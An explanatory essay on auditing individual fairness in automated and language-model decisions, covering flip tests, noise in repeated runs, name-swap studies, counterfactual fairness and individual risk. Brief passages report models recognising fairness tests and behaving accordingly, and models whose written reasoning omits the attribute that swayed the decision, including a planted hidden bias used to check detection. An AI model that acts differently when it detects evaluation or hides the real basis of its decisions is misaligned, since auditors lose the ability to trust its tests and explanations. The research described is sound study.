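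Barach defines a biased decision as one that flips, and a flip depends on the same two scores as the shift, so the 0.963 isn't evidence that the test finds decisions that are unfair in any other sense. It also has little practical use, since anyone with both scores can see whether they fall on different sides of the cut-off. Barach's reviewers, working down from the largest shift, would find half of the harmed candidates in the first 1% of files but would need 34% of the files to find 80% of them. A list of everyone who failed the first time and passed the second would contain all the harmed candidates and cover 0.9% of the files.

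The other 7.1% of decisions flipped from pass to fail when Barach reset people's details to supposedly advantaged values. Only 12.8% of candidates had passed before the reset, so it roughly halved the number who passed. Age is the most likely reason. American law protects workers over 40, and Barach counts them as disadvantaged, but older people tend to earn more in these census records, and the model was trained to predict high earnings. Removing the "over 40" marker would then lower their scores.

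Changing several protected attributes at once can undercount the people harmed. If a woman of 50 loses ten points for her sex and gains twelve for her age, resetting both shows a net gain of two points from those attributes, and the audit records no harm. An auditor should therefore change each attribute separately as well as all of them together.

One rejected candidate scored 28.1 as recorded and 66.3 after the protected attributes were reset, a shift of about 38 points. Barach's itemised explanation accounts for only 21.5 of those points: 9.8 for sex, 7.2 for age and 4.5 for race. The 38-point shift comes from the model itself, while the itemised figures come from a simpler linear approximation of it. The candidate therefore has strong evidence that the protected attributes changed the result, but weaker evidence of how much each one contributed.

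More basically, the test can find only the influence of facts on the auditor's list. If the list left out postcodes, the lender would pass perfectly. When Barach changed every decision that flipped to its alternative outcome, women's selection rate rose from 8% to 45% of men's, still far below the 80% benchmark. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the ratio for race rose only from 0.645 to 0.703. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features he had counted as merit, such as education and working hours, which also differ between groups. Whether an auditor should change those too depends on how group membership affected them, which a flip test doesn't address.

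### Why one swapped name proves little

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that outputs yes or no for each application. Such a model's output is usually partly random, so it may approve an application and then refuse an identical copy.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in medicine. They ran sixteen invented patient cases through an AI agent ten times each without changing a word, and compared the runs in pairs. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The researchers had given the agent no criteria for advising caution, so some of that disagreement may reflect a vague question. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

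The main model gave the same answer all ten times for 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision. Its answers varied only in the other 21, and these contested cases are also where a flip test is most likely to find a difference.

The table gives invented results for three applicants. The auditor submitted each file 100 times with a southern address and 100 times with a northern one.

| Applicant | Southern approvals | Northern approvals | Pairs of identical files with different decisions | Southern–northern pairs with different decisions |
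| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A3 | 50 | 50 | 51% | 50% |
| B1 | 97 | 97 | 6% | 6% |
| B2 | 40 | 70 | 45% | 54% |

The address has a large effect on B2's chances and no effect on those of the other two. But an auditor who ran each version once would have trouble seeing this. B2 would be refused with the southern address and approved with the northern one 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7). A3 would show the same apparent bias 25% of the time by chance.

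A few more runs might not settle it. Suppose B2's file got four approvals out of ten with the southern address and seven out of ten with the northern one. The auditor would have reason to suspect the address, but if both versions really had a 55% probability of approval, a gap of three or more would still appear in roughly a quarter of such experiments. If each version were run 100 times and got 40 and 70 approvals, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

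A name can suggest age, class or nationality as well as race or sex. A model might also respond to one name differently from other names associated with the same group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that different signals of the same group membership, such as names and explicit labels, don't have the same effects. A test of one person's file should therefore use several names for each group and run each name more than once.

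### Separating a shift from noise

The table's last two columns have an exact relationship, which Bellibatlu and colleagues derive. If p is the chance of approval with the original file and q is the chance with the changed file, then

chance of a flip = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets comes from noise. It is the sum of the chance that two runs of the original file disagree and the chance that two runs of the changed file disagree, so halving it gives their average. The last term comes from the effect of the change. For B2, noise contributes 0.45 and the effect contributes 0.3², or 0.09, for a total of 0.54.

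Flip rates are bad at revealing small biases because the formula squares the effect. If an address lowered everyone's chances by ten percentage points, it would add only one percentage point to the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a flip rate no higher than the noise isn't evidence of fairness. They recommend counting the flips in each direction, because noise alone should produce about as many flips against southerners as in their favour.

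Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FAIRPAIR*, make a similar comparison for written text. Their method has a model continue a sentence about a man called John and the same sentence about a woman called Jane, 100 times each. A second model rewrites John's continuations so that they are about Jane, which stops the names themselves from counting as a difference. The researchers then calculate

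ratio = B² / (V₁ × V₂),

where B is the average difference between the two sets of texts, and V₁ and V₂ are the average differences within each set. A ratio close to 1 means that John's and Jane's texts differ about as much as repeated texts about the same person.

For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the John and Jane texts differed by 81.4% on a measure of shared words. But texts about John also differed from one another by 78.7%, and texts about Jane by 81.3%, so the ratio was only 1.04. For the smaller GPT-2, it was 1.00. Both models are long out of date, but the method can be used on others. For the yes-or-no answers in the table, the ratio is 1.42 for B2 and 0.98 for A3.

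Yang (2025), in *Malice, inequality, instability, or ignorance?*, divides the problem more finely. The thesis splits a language model's total "discrimination risk" into four parts: bias (systematic error overall), disparity (variation between groups), sensitivity (variation between contexts) and uncertainty (random variation). The split comes from repeated use of the law of total variance, which says that

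total variance = average variance within the sets + variance between the sets' averages.

B2's 200 runs illustrate one such step. The overall approval rate is 55%, so the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The variance is 0.24 within the southern runs and 0.21 within the northern runs, an average of 0.225. The remaining 0.0225 comes from the address.

By this calculation, the address accounts for only 9% of the variance, even though it cuts B2's chance of a loan from 70% to 40%. Breaking down the variance helps show where a model's inconsistency comes from, but B2 would learn much more from the two approval rates.

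Those rates describe B2's chances, but B2 received a single refusal. The model also refused B2 in 30 of the 100 northern runs, so nobody can be certain that a northern address would have changed this decision. A person can still complain about worse odds, as they could if someone removed some of their tickets from a lottery.

The lender could try to remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable next word (a "temperature" of zero). In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, this eliminated disagreement between repeated runs for three of four models on the researchers' own computer. A model on a commercial service still gave conflicting answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking a majority vote over five runs reduced disagreement between the main model's runs by 39%. These steps make the lender's decisions more consistent but not fairer. A vote over five runs would cut B2's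 chance of a loan from 40% to 32% with the southern address and raise it from 70% to 84% with the northern one.

### Name and gender swaps on recent models

One of the largest recent tests of individual cases is in emergency medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) added first names to 9,346 patient records from a Boston hospital and had five language models rate how urgently each patient needed care. The models then rated the same records again with the patient's gender and name changed. The share of ratings that changed ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

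DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most one-sided model. Its changes went against women 2.15 times as often as against men. Nemotron had the most flips, but its changes went against women slightly less often than against men (0.92 to 1), a net tilt of about two percentage points against men. Gemini-3-Flash changed only 11.7% of its ratings, but those changes went against women 1.34 times as often as against men, a net tilt of about two points against women.

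Averaging over men and women would therefore make Nemotron and Gemini look about equally mild, although changing the name and gender altered nearly four times as many of Nemotron's ratings as Gemini's. Chance explains very little of the change in Gemini's ratings. When the researchers removed name, age and gender from the records, Gemini's flip rate fell to 0.5%, about the same as the 0.4% from repeating a test. A patient whose rating drops because of the name and gender on the file has grounds for complaint even if another patient's rating went up.

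Removing those details also removed DeepSeek's bias against women. But when the researchers put age back in, some of the bias returned, at a ratio of 1.25 to 1. A fact that seems medically relevant can therefore reintroduce bias, much as a postcode does for the lender. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) finds that in a simulated triage task, models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rely too much on proxies that predict nothing, and adjust too little when the same proxies become informative.

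Recent flip rates are lower in hiring and lending. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on invented cases from ten fields. Changing names or other signs of identity flipped 2.7% of hiring decisions, 0.9% of healthcare decisions and none of the lending decisions. Each of these rates comes from only about 110 answers across all the models, so the true rate for lending could be as high as 3.4%. On cases based on real COMPAS records, GPT-5.2 changed its decision 7.5% of the time.

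The researchers conclude that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective, because the average flip rate of 2.2% is below a noise level of about 5%. This comparison looks unreliable, because if the names had no effect, swapping them should produce about as many flips as noise does, and it produced fewer than half as many. The 5% came from separate control cases with small changes in wording, which must have been less stable than the cases with swapped names. The right baseline would have been repeated runs of the same cases.

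Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked at averages instead and tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put 40 different names on the same job applications, credit files and emergency cases, and made over 40,000 requests. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates overall, and the gap in callback rates between groups was 0.2 percentage points.

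This is good evidence against a large average bias in these models, at least when a name is the only clue to someone's group. It is weaker evidence about individual applicants, since flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The models also tended to recognise the simpler tests. When they had to rank candidates whose files differed only by name, they declared a tie every time. When asked to describe the purpose of the request in their own words, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Disguising the test by varying the candidates' qualifications cut that figure to 2%, and the rankings still showed no clear demographic effect. Being first on the list mattered at least as much as any group difference the researchers measured.

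Medical results are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex across 17 models, none of which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models' pain ratings for these groups were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and the first part of the study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Differences between models and settings were far larger. The same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

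### Reasons that leave the attribute out

B2 might hope to avoid this testing by reading the model's reasoning. Many language models write it out before they answer, and a postcode or name that affected the decision might appear there.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for attributes that shifted models' decisions in a consistent direction but rarely appeared as reasons. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one attribute. A language model proposed the attributes, another wrote the altered versions, and a third checked whether the reasoning cited the attribute as a factor.

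The shifts ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, while 5% to 20% of pairs got different decisions. For example, if 20% of pairs differ and the average shift is 4 points, 12% of pairs favour one version and 8% favour the other. Every shift found for gender favoured women, and every shift found for race or ethnicity favoured the minority. The models tested were older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the direction may not hold for newer models.

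In one example, a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 and a poor credit score applies for a $115,486 loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the income as implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model treated the same income as a strength and approved the loan. Across 1,490 applications, describing the applicant as a member of a minority raised the approval rate by 6 percentage points. The model's reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision flipped.

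Someone who saw only the refusal would probably find it convincing, since that income is unusual for a janitor. The problem appears only when the two versions are compared. But the researchers ran each version once, and the model's answers vary somewhat at random, so this pair alone doesn't prove that ethnicity caused the refusal. The model might have counted the income against the applicant in one run and not in the next, whatever his ethnicity. The evidence for an effect comes from the whole set of applications, and measuring how much ethnicity mattered in the janitor's case would require running his file repeatedly.

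Basu and Chakraborty also compared the explanations behind 140 flipped decisions, including flips caused by changes in wording or in the prestige of a source. In 80% of them, the two explanations differed in substance as well as in outcome. They take this as a sign of bias rather than noise, but that doesn't follow, because a model that reaches a different answer by chance will usually write a different justification too.

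The 1.7% isn't typical of how models reason. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded any attribute that a model cited in more than 30% of the relevant answers, so the remaining attributes were bound to have low rates. To check that the method can find a hidden influence, they secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and not mention it. The method detected 85% of these planted biases.

Models also differ in how much they disclose. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, Grok sometimes openly counted an applicant's background in their favour. In loan decisions, it noted the background and called it irrelevant to the finances. Calling a fact irrelevant is no more reliable than not mentioning it, since a model can do so and still give different answers when the fact changes.

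## What would have happened to the same person in another group

A flip test changes one fact in a person's file and leaves the rest unchanged. That can be the wrong comparison if the person's group has already affected the other facts. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) imagine a researcher, Clara, who has 12 papers and is denied tenure at a university that considers only publications. Mike also has 12 papers and no tenure, so changing "female" to "male" in Clara's file would not change the decision. But Clara is a mother, and research on academics finds that parenthood takes more working time from women than from men. Álvarez and Ruggieri ask whether she should instead be compared with Vincent, who has 18 papers and tenure.

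The loan applicants may have the same problem. Their merit figures are accurate but may still reflect unequal pay. Suppose employers have long paid members of group B less, leaving them with smaller savings, and people with small savings really are riskier borrowers. B5, a northern member of B, has a merit of 58. The lender refuses B5, and no flip test would change the decision, since the lender ignores groups and northerners lose no points. Rerunning the lender's rule can't show whether B5 would have reached 60 with equal pay.

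### A small causal model

To answer that question, an auditor needs a causal model, which describes what causes each fact about a person. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard kind of causal model, made up of the recorded facts, unrecorded background factors, and equations that produce the facts from their causes.

Such a model is usually drawn as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For the lender, arrows run from group to both merit and postcode, from both of those to the score, and from the score to the decision. Another arrow runs to merit from the applicant's background, which stands for everything that affects merit but doesn't depend on group, such as self-discipline or luck. No arrow runs directly from group to score, because the lender never looks at anyone's group.

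The equations here are invented. Let G be 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A, and let S be 1 for a southern postcode and 0 for a northern one:

merit = background − 4G

score = merit − 6S.

Being in B therefore lowers a person's merit by four points. Suppose also that the southerners in B would have lived in the north if they had been in A.

### Working out one case

Kusner and colleagues call a decision rule counterfactually fair if each person's chance of each outcome would be the same had they belonged to another group. For B2, this requires

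P(approved if in A | B2's file) = P(approved if in B | B2's file).

The file stays on the right of the bar on both sides because it is the evidence about who B2 is. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background. B2 is in group B and has a merit of 64, so the background must be 64 + 4 = 68.
2. Change the group. Set G to 0 and keep the background at 68.
3. Recompute everything that depends on group. B2's merit becomes 68 and the postcode becomes northern, so the score is 68 and the lender approves the loan.

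The same steps give these results for the other members of B:

| Applicant | Actual merit | Actual score | Score as a member of A | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1 | 75 | 69 | 79 | approved both times |
| B2 | 64 | 58 | 68 | refused, then approved |
| B3 | 61 | 61 | 65 | approved both times |
| B4 | 44 | 38 | 48 | refused both times |
| B5 | 58 | 58 | 62 | refused, then approved |

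B2 and B5 have the same score, and both are denied a loan because of their group. The lender took six points from B2, while B5 had already lost four points before applying.

Correcting B5's refusal would conflict with the merit ordering of Joseph and colleagues. If the lender approved B5, a member of group A with a merit of 59 could point to a successful applicant with less merit. Under the causal model, however, B5 has the better background, 62 against 59. The conflict is over whether a borrower's merit should include the effects of unequal pay.

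Kusner and colleagues accept that even perfect predictions can be unfair. If group membership makes people more likely to default, a lender that predicts every default correctly still fails their test. They also concede that banks may feel unfairly treated if they must lend at rates that don't match borrowers' chances of success.

### Building a rule that passes

A rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only facts that group membership doesn't affect. Few recorded facts meet that condition, so Kusner and colleagues estimate the background and base the decision on that estimate.

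Their simplest example concerns car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that knows only a car's colour will overcharge members of that race. If it also knows each driver's race, it can allow for the difference in taste and estimate aggressiveness. In a linear model, an ordinary regression on both colour and race does this, whereas a regression on colour alone is unfair.

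The insurer therefore has to use race to be fair in this sense. Similarly, the lender would have to add four points for every member of B, which requires recording who belongs to B. This could be a serious legal obstacle. Álvarez and Ruggieri write that models may not take protected attributes as inputs under current European practice.

Kusner and colleagues tried the approach on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and an entrance test. One version assumes that a student's knowledge, which can't be observed directly, affects earlier grades, test scores and first-year grades. Another predicts earlier grades and test scores from race and sex alone, then uses only the differences between those predictions and the student's actual results. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all the recorded facts, 0.894 without race and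 sex, 0.918 with the differences and 0.929 with estimated knowledge.

Accuracy therefore fell by only about 5% or 6%. But using the remainders assumes that a fair prediction should ignore the whole average difference between groups, and the data can't test that assumption. The researchers also judged the other models' fairness against a causal model that they had assumed. They defend this as normal for testing an algorithm, which is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the causal model is right about law students.

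Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that all this work mostly reproduces demographic parity, a simple group measure. If backgrounds have the same distribution in both groups, a rule that uses only background will approve equal shares of each. Kusner and colleagues derive parity only under extra conditions, and the reply *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. Among the original eight applicants, deciding by background approves two of four in A and three of four in B, because backgrounds happen to differ between these small groups.

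### Comparing with real people near the counterfactual

A computed counterfactual describes a hypothetical person, but a court may want evidence about real people. In the 2025 version of *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Álvarez and Ruggieri compare real applicants. For a woman who has applied to a bank, they compare the refusal rate among the k women most similar to her with the rate among k similar men, as in ordinary situation testing. But they choose men whose files resemble what hers would have been had she been a man, rather than her actual file.

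A higher refusal rate among the women counts as potential discrimination. The difference in refusal rates is statistically significant if its confidence interval excludes zero.

The researchers simulated 5,000 loan applications in which being a woman lowered salary and, with it, savings. They also used the law school records with an admissions rule they invented, which admitted about 2% of applicants. With 15 neighbours in each group, the methods flagged these numbers of people:

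| Method | Women, simulated loans | Non-white applicants, law school | Women, law school |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 | 33 | 77 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, neighbours only | 288 | 256 | 78 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 | 231 | 56 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, with the person and their counterfactual added | 420 | 286 | 99 |

The average files explain the difference between 55 and 288. The bank refused 92% of the women similar to those whom only the counterfactual version flagged. These similar women earned about $86,000 on average. The bank also refused 99% of the men whose files resembled the flagged women's, so ordinary situation testing found nothing wrong. The men who resembled the flagged women's counterfactuals earned about $97,000 on average, and the bank refused only 5% of them.

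For women applying to law school, the two versions barely differ, at 77 and 78. This is probably because sex has little effect on grades and test scores in the causal model, which follows the one by Kusner and colleagues. A woman's counterfactual would then have almost the same grades and scores as she does.

A method that flags more people isn't necessarily better. On the loan data, the last method flags everyone who fails counterfactual fairness and 44 other women. Álvarez and Ruggieri present such cases as evidence that a rule can be counterfactually fair and still discriminate. But their figures imply that all 44 women had received loans. In these cases, the bank refused nobody in the male comparison group, which includes the woman's own counterfactual, so if it had refused the woman, she would have failed counterfactual fairness and wouldn't be among the 44. The women's neighbours may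 well have a complaint, but it is odd to count women who got loans as victims of a refusal.

The method is more useful for testing how much support a counterfactual has. Of the 376 women whose decisions fail counterfactual fairness, 241 have a statistically significant difference between their two groups. In one of the other cases, the bank refused the woman, all 15 of her neighbours and all 15 real men in the comparison group, and would have approved only the imaginary man.

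The researchers also compared two ways of handling race and sex together. When they tested for each separately, only eight non-white women showed discrimination on both grounds, whereas a single test that treated non-white women as one category flagged 130. Álvarez and Ruggieri see this as support for recognising such combinations in law, since European law recognises only claims that succeed on each ground separately. In the cases that only the single test found, however, refusal rates differed mainly by race. The two groups compared had rates of 93% and 23% in the test for race, and 96% and 94% in the test for sex, so a claim based on race alone would have covered most of these women.

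### Which differences the comparator should keep

Álvarez and Ruggieri call Mike a *ceteris paribus* comparator, meaning that everything except the protected attribute stays the same. Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, meaning that whatever the protected attribute has affected changes too. They don't claim that either is always right.

An auditor can also adjust some features and not others. Kusner and colleagues give the example of the University of California at Berkeley, where women once had a lower admission rate partly because they applied to more competitive courses. Someone who regards the choice of course as free can leave it unchanged in the counterfactual and ask only whether sex affected admission in other ways. In the loan example, if the auditor keeps merit fixed and lets the postcode change, B2 has a complaint and B5 doesn't. If merit may change too, both applicants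 have a complaint.

The choice depends partly on what the complaint is about. B2's complaint is about the lender's own conduct, while B5's is about the conduct of employers, and the lender has only passed on its effects. Some people will think a lender has no duty to make up for low wages. Others will reply that disadvantages never end if each institution may pass on those created by the one before. European law allows for both views. An apparently neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful, but the organisation may defend it as a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim.

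The adjusted comparison also requires an estimate of how many fewer papers Clara published because of motherhood. If motherhood reduced her output by six papers, Vincent is a good comparator. If it reduced her output by two, she should be compared with a man who has 14, and we aren't told whether the university would give him tenure. Research can estimate the average reduction for mothers, but Clara's may have been larger or smaller.

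### Two models that fit the same data

No amount of data on other people would settle Clara's own number. Suppose backgrounds in the loan example are spread symmetrically around 60. The model above then implies average merits of 60 in A and 56 in B. A second model keeps the equation for A but reverses the effect of background in B:

merit in B = 116 − background.

This also gives B an average merit of 56, with exactly the same spread. It would describe a world in which background consists of something like outspokenness, which employers reward in one group and punish in the other. Anyone who sees only the merit figures for the two groups can't tell the models apart, but they disagree about individuals:

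| Applicant | Actual merit | Merit in A, first model | Merit in A, second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B2 | 64 | 68 | 52 |
| B4 | 44 | 48 | 72 |
| B5 | 58 | 62 | 58 |

In the first model, B5 lost a loan because of group membership. In the second, if both had been in another group, B5 would have had the same merit and would still have been refused, while B4 would have been one of the strongest applicants.

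*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) uses a similar reversal to illustrate a general result. When a protected attribute affects the outcome through other features, observational data can't determine the effect for one person, even if the auditor knows the whole causal diagram and there are no hidden common causes. The diagram shows which variables affect which, but the effect for one person depends on the equations relating them. Experiments wouldn't solve the problem either, as Kusner and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, so many sets of equations fit any experimental result.

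Defenders can rule out the second model by assuming that whatever raises merit in one group also raises it in the other. *Causal Fairness Analysis* accepts that such assumptions can make the individual effect computable, but calls them strong. The assumption seems plausible in most cases for savings and pay, but it is less plausible for traits that people judge differently in men and women, such as ambition.

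*Causal Fairness Analysis* also argues that a full model would require knowing what decision-makers were thinking or having access to companies' internal systems. This is less of a problem for an automated decision if the auditor can rerun the rule. The model's last equation, which gives the decision, is then known exactly, and the only uncertainty is how group membership affected the features.

### What bounds can still say

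Without the extra assumption, an auditor can work out the lowest and highest answers that fit the data. Suppose the lender approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and the groups have the same distribution of backgrounds. If everyone in B had belonged to A, 50% of them would have got loans, so at least 10% of the group were refused a loan because they were in B. The figure could be as high as 50% if everyone in B who now gets a loan would have been refused as a member of A. Since the lender refuses 60% of group B, between 17% and 83% of those refused would have been approved as members of A.

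B5 would learn from this that the complaint might be justified, but not much more. If nobody in B would have done worse as a member of A, the answer is exactly 17%. The quantity behind this calculation is the probability that a person would get one outcome in one group and the opposite in the other. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes it as the simplest counterfactual that data can't identify.

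*PC-Fairness* (2019) offers a general method for more complicated diagrams, which searches all the causal models that fit the data and reports the largest and smallest effects. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, instead draw many models at random from those that fit and report the range containing 95% of the results.

They applied this to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. Women with at most two prior offences and a current misdemeanour charge would have been 8 to 47 percentage points more likely to get a high risk score if they had been men. Women with more than two priors and a felony charge would have been 2 to 41 points less likely to get one if they had been men. For the other two combinations of priors and charge, the range includes zero, so the data don't show whether being a man would have raised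 or lowered that chance.

The result for race depends heavily on the diagram. African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high COMPAS score. But the diagram, which the researchers obtained from an algorithm and some assumptions of their own, has no path of arrows from race to the score. In this model, changing a defendant's race therefore has no effect on the score, and COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair by race. The whole gap counts as a "spurious" effect of unrecorded common causes, such as where people live.

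Rho and colleagues argue that this effect should still count as unfair. Many people would instead object to the diagram, because it implies that a defendant's race does not even affect the number of recorded prior offences. The bounds allow for uncertainty about the equations but not for mistakes in the diagram, which can make a confident answer wrong.

### Whether race or sex can change while the person stays the same

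Some statisticians have another objection, which would remain even if the data were perfect. They hold that causal effects make sense only for things that somebody could, at least in principle, change. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that this view rules out race and gender, because nobody can assign them to a person. It also reports that VanderWeele and Robinson proposed in 2014 to avoid the problem by asking what would happen if people changed something else, such as socioeconomic status or education.

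Kusner and colleagues give a similar answer. They treat an imagined change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even though nobody could make them all at once. For B5, the shorthand would stand for equal pay, so nobody has to imagine B5 with different ancestors.

*Which Effect of Race?* (2026) quotes a deeper objection from the legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann, who concludes that "race cannot be conceptualized as an isolated treatment". She understands race as a social category, so it isn't a separate fact about a person that could change while everything else stayed the same. Other scholars say the same about sex.

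In the loan example, this means that low pay and a home in the south may be part of what it is to belong to B, not just effects of belonging to it. If so, the arrows from group to merit and postcode are wrong, because an auditor who removed everything they point to would have no "group" left to change. It is also doubtful that B5 has background qualities that would be the same in either group, as the first of the three steps assumes. Someone who grew up in A would have had different schools, neighbours and expectations, and it is hard to say what would have stayed the same.

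Álvarez and Ruggieri partly agree with Kohler-Hausmann. They think she is right to criticise comparisons like the one between Clara and Mike, but complain that she provides no alternative, and they offer the adjusted comparator as their response. But they still treat the protected attribute as a separate cause of the other features, so they don't answer the objection that those features partly make up the attribute.

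*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) tries to answer this objection. It accepts that race may consist of other features and treats race as a higher-level description of them. Critics worry that changing one of those features would change what race is, which would make any causal model unstable. The paper replies that the decision under audit hasn't happened yet, so it can't be one of the features that make up the person's race, and race can still be a cause of it. This seems right for B2's refusal, but it helps less with B5's merit, which depends on years of earlier treatment that may well be part of belonging to B.

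An auditor can also ask about the lender instead of the applicant. *Which Effect of Race?* describes studies that imagine a decision-maker who could meet either a Black person or a different person who is White, so nobody's race has to change. In the same way, an auditor can establish that the lender would approve a northerner with B2's merit, without knowing how B2 would have lived in group A. This does not help B5, because the lender would refuse any northerner with a merit of 58.

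B5 therefore needs some version of the counterfactual. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone who uses one must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Some scholars discussed in *Which Effect of Race?* go further and hold that the question of what race causes is inseparable from moral questions.

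A more modest reading of the counterfactual can avoid this criticism. The four extra points would then reflect a judgment that a lender should disregard the effect of unequal pay, and that B5 should count as similar to a member of A with a merit of 62. Kusner and colleagues note that treating people with the same background alike is a version of Dwork and colleagues' condition. B5 could support the four points with evidence about wages, and the lender could dispute the number or deny that wages are its responsibility, without either needing to know who B5 would have been in another group.

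## Whether one person has a true risk

The loan example assumes that every applicant's merit figure is accurate. Many individual measures need a similar assumption. Joseph and colleagues' merit ordering compares applicants by their probability of repaying, and anyone who complains that a lender misjudged them implies that there was a correct judgement to make. Suppose merit is the percentage chance that an applicant repays, so that A3 has a 57% chance. A3 will take out the loan at most once, and neither repayment nor default would show whether 57% was right.

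### One applicant, several repayment rates

A lender gets such percentages from other people's records. Suppose 57% of past borrowers with A3's income repaid, and 64% of those in A3's occupation did. Only 12 past borrowers shared both, and 6 of them (50%) repaid. A3 fits all three groups, but with a cut-off of 60%, the lender would approve A3 only if it went by occupation alone.

This is the reference class problem. One person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the data don't show which rate is that person's own. The narrowest group uses the most information, but it has only 12 people, so a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80% would fit the record. Each further fact about A3 makes the group smaller. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe a life insurer with the same problem. It could take account of a customer's weight,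 job, marital status and vaccination history, but if it used everything it knew, it would have too few similar customers to learn from.

### Trying to get from groups to a person

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Dawid (2014) looks for a definition that would avoid this choice. He gives the example of a student called Karl, who may fail a statistics exam. Karl's risk could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. These might be 10% and 40%. Both are sensible, but neither uses all the evidence. A better figure would combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam. Dawid says this is possible in principle but requires advanced mathematics and is very hard in practice.

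If Karl could resit the exam many times, his failure rate would concern only him and this exam. But passing might make him more confident, and failing less so. Dawid models this with an urn containing one red ball for success and one green ball for failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, so early results influence later ones. The share of red draws eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If Karl ends up passing 90% of the time, this is partly because he happened to pass his first few attempts. It would be odd to call 90% his chance of passing on the first attempt, when the urn held one ball of each colour. Dawid sees the same difficulty in criminal careers, since committing one offence may make another more likely.

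Perhaps the rate would settle if the lender kept adding facts about A3. Dawid calls this limit "deep" risk and finds little evidence that it exists. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because the matching group eventually shrinks to A3 alone. If the lender knew everything, the risk might be 0 or 1, just as a coin toss might be predictable to someone who knew everything about the coin and the thumb that tosses it.

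### Testing forecasts about individuals

Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with forecasts for individuals and asking how group rates could discredit them. A basic requirement is calibration, which means, for example, that about 60% of the people given a 60% chance of repaying do repay. A useless forecaster can meet this requirement by always announcing a 50% chance of rain in a place where it rains every other day. Checking only odd-numbered days exposes the problem, because it rains on all of them or none. In Dawid's strictest version of the requirement, the checker can select cases using any information the forecaster had at the time.

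If two forecasters use the same information and pass all of these checks, the gap between their forecasts shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows. This result is striking because it derives figures for individuals from group rates alone. But it holds only in the long run. A lender could change A3's forecast from 57% to 5% and still pass, because one forecast makes no difference over infinitely many cases. Dawid adds that no method can guarantee forecasts that pass for every possible sequence of outcomes.

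The figures also depend on what the lender knows. Among people with a 57% chance given their income and credit history, some might have a 40% chance and others 75% once the lender also knows their savings. These more detailed figures average 57% across the group, so the original forecast was correct for people with that income and credit history.

Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist, although forecasts with a good record can still be useful. On this view, a merit figure always depends on which facts are used to calculate it. A2 and B2 are one point apart, and their order might reverse if the lender learned about their savings. B2 has stronger grounds for complaining about the postcode, because a flip test can show the six-point deduction even if nobody knows B2's true risk.

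### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

The reference class problem also affects calibration within groups, a group measure that requires a score to match the actual rate in each group:

P(outcome | score r, group A) = P(outcome | score r, group B) = r.

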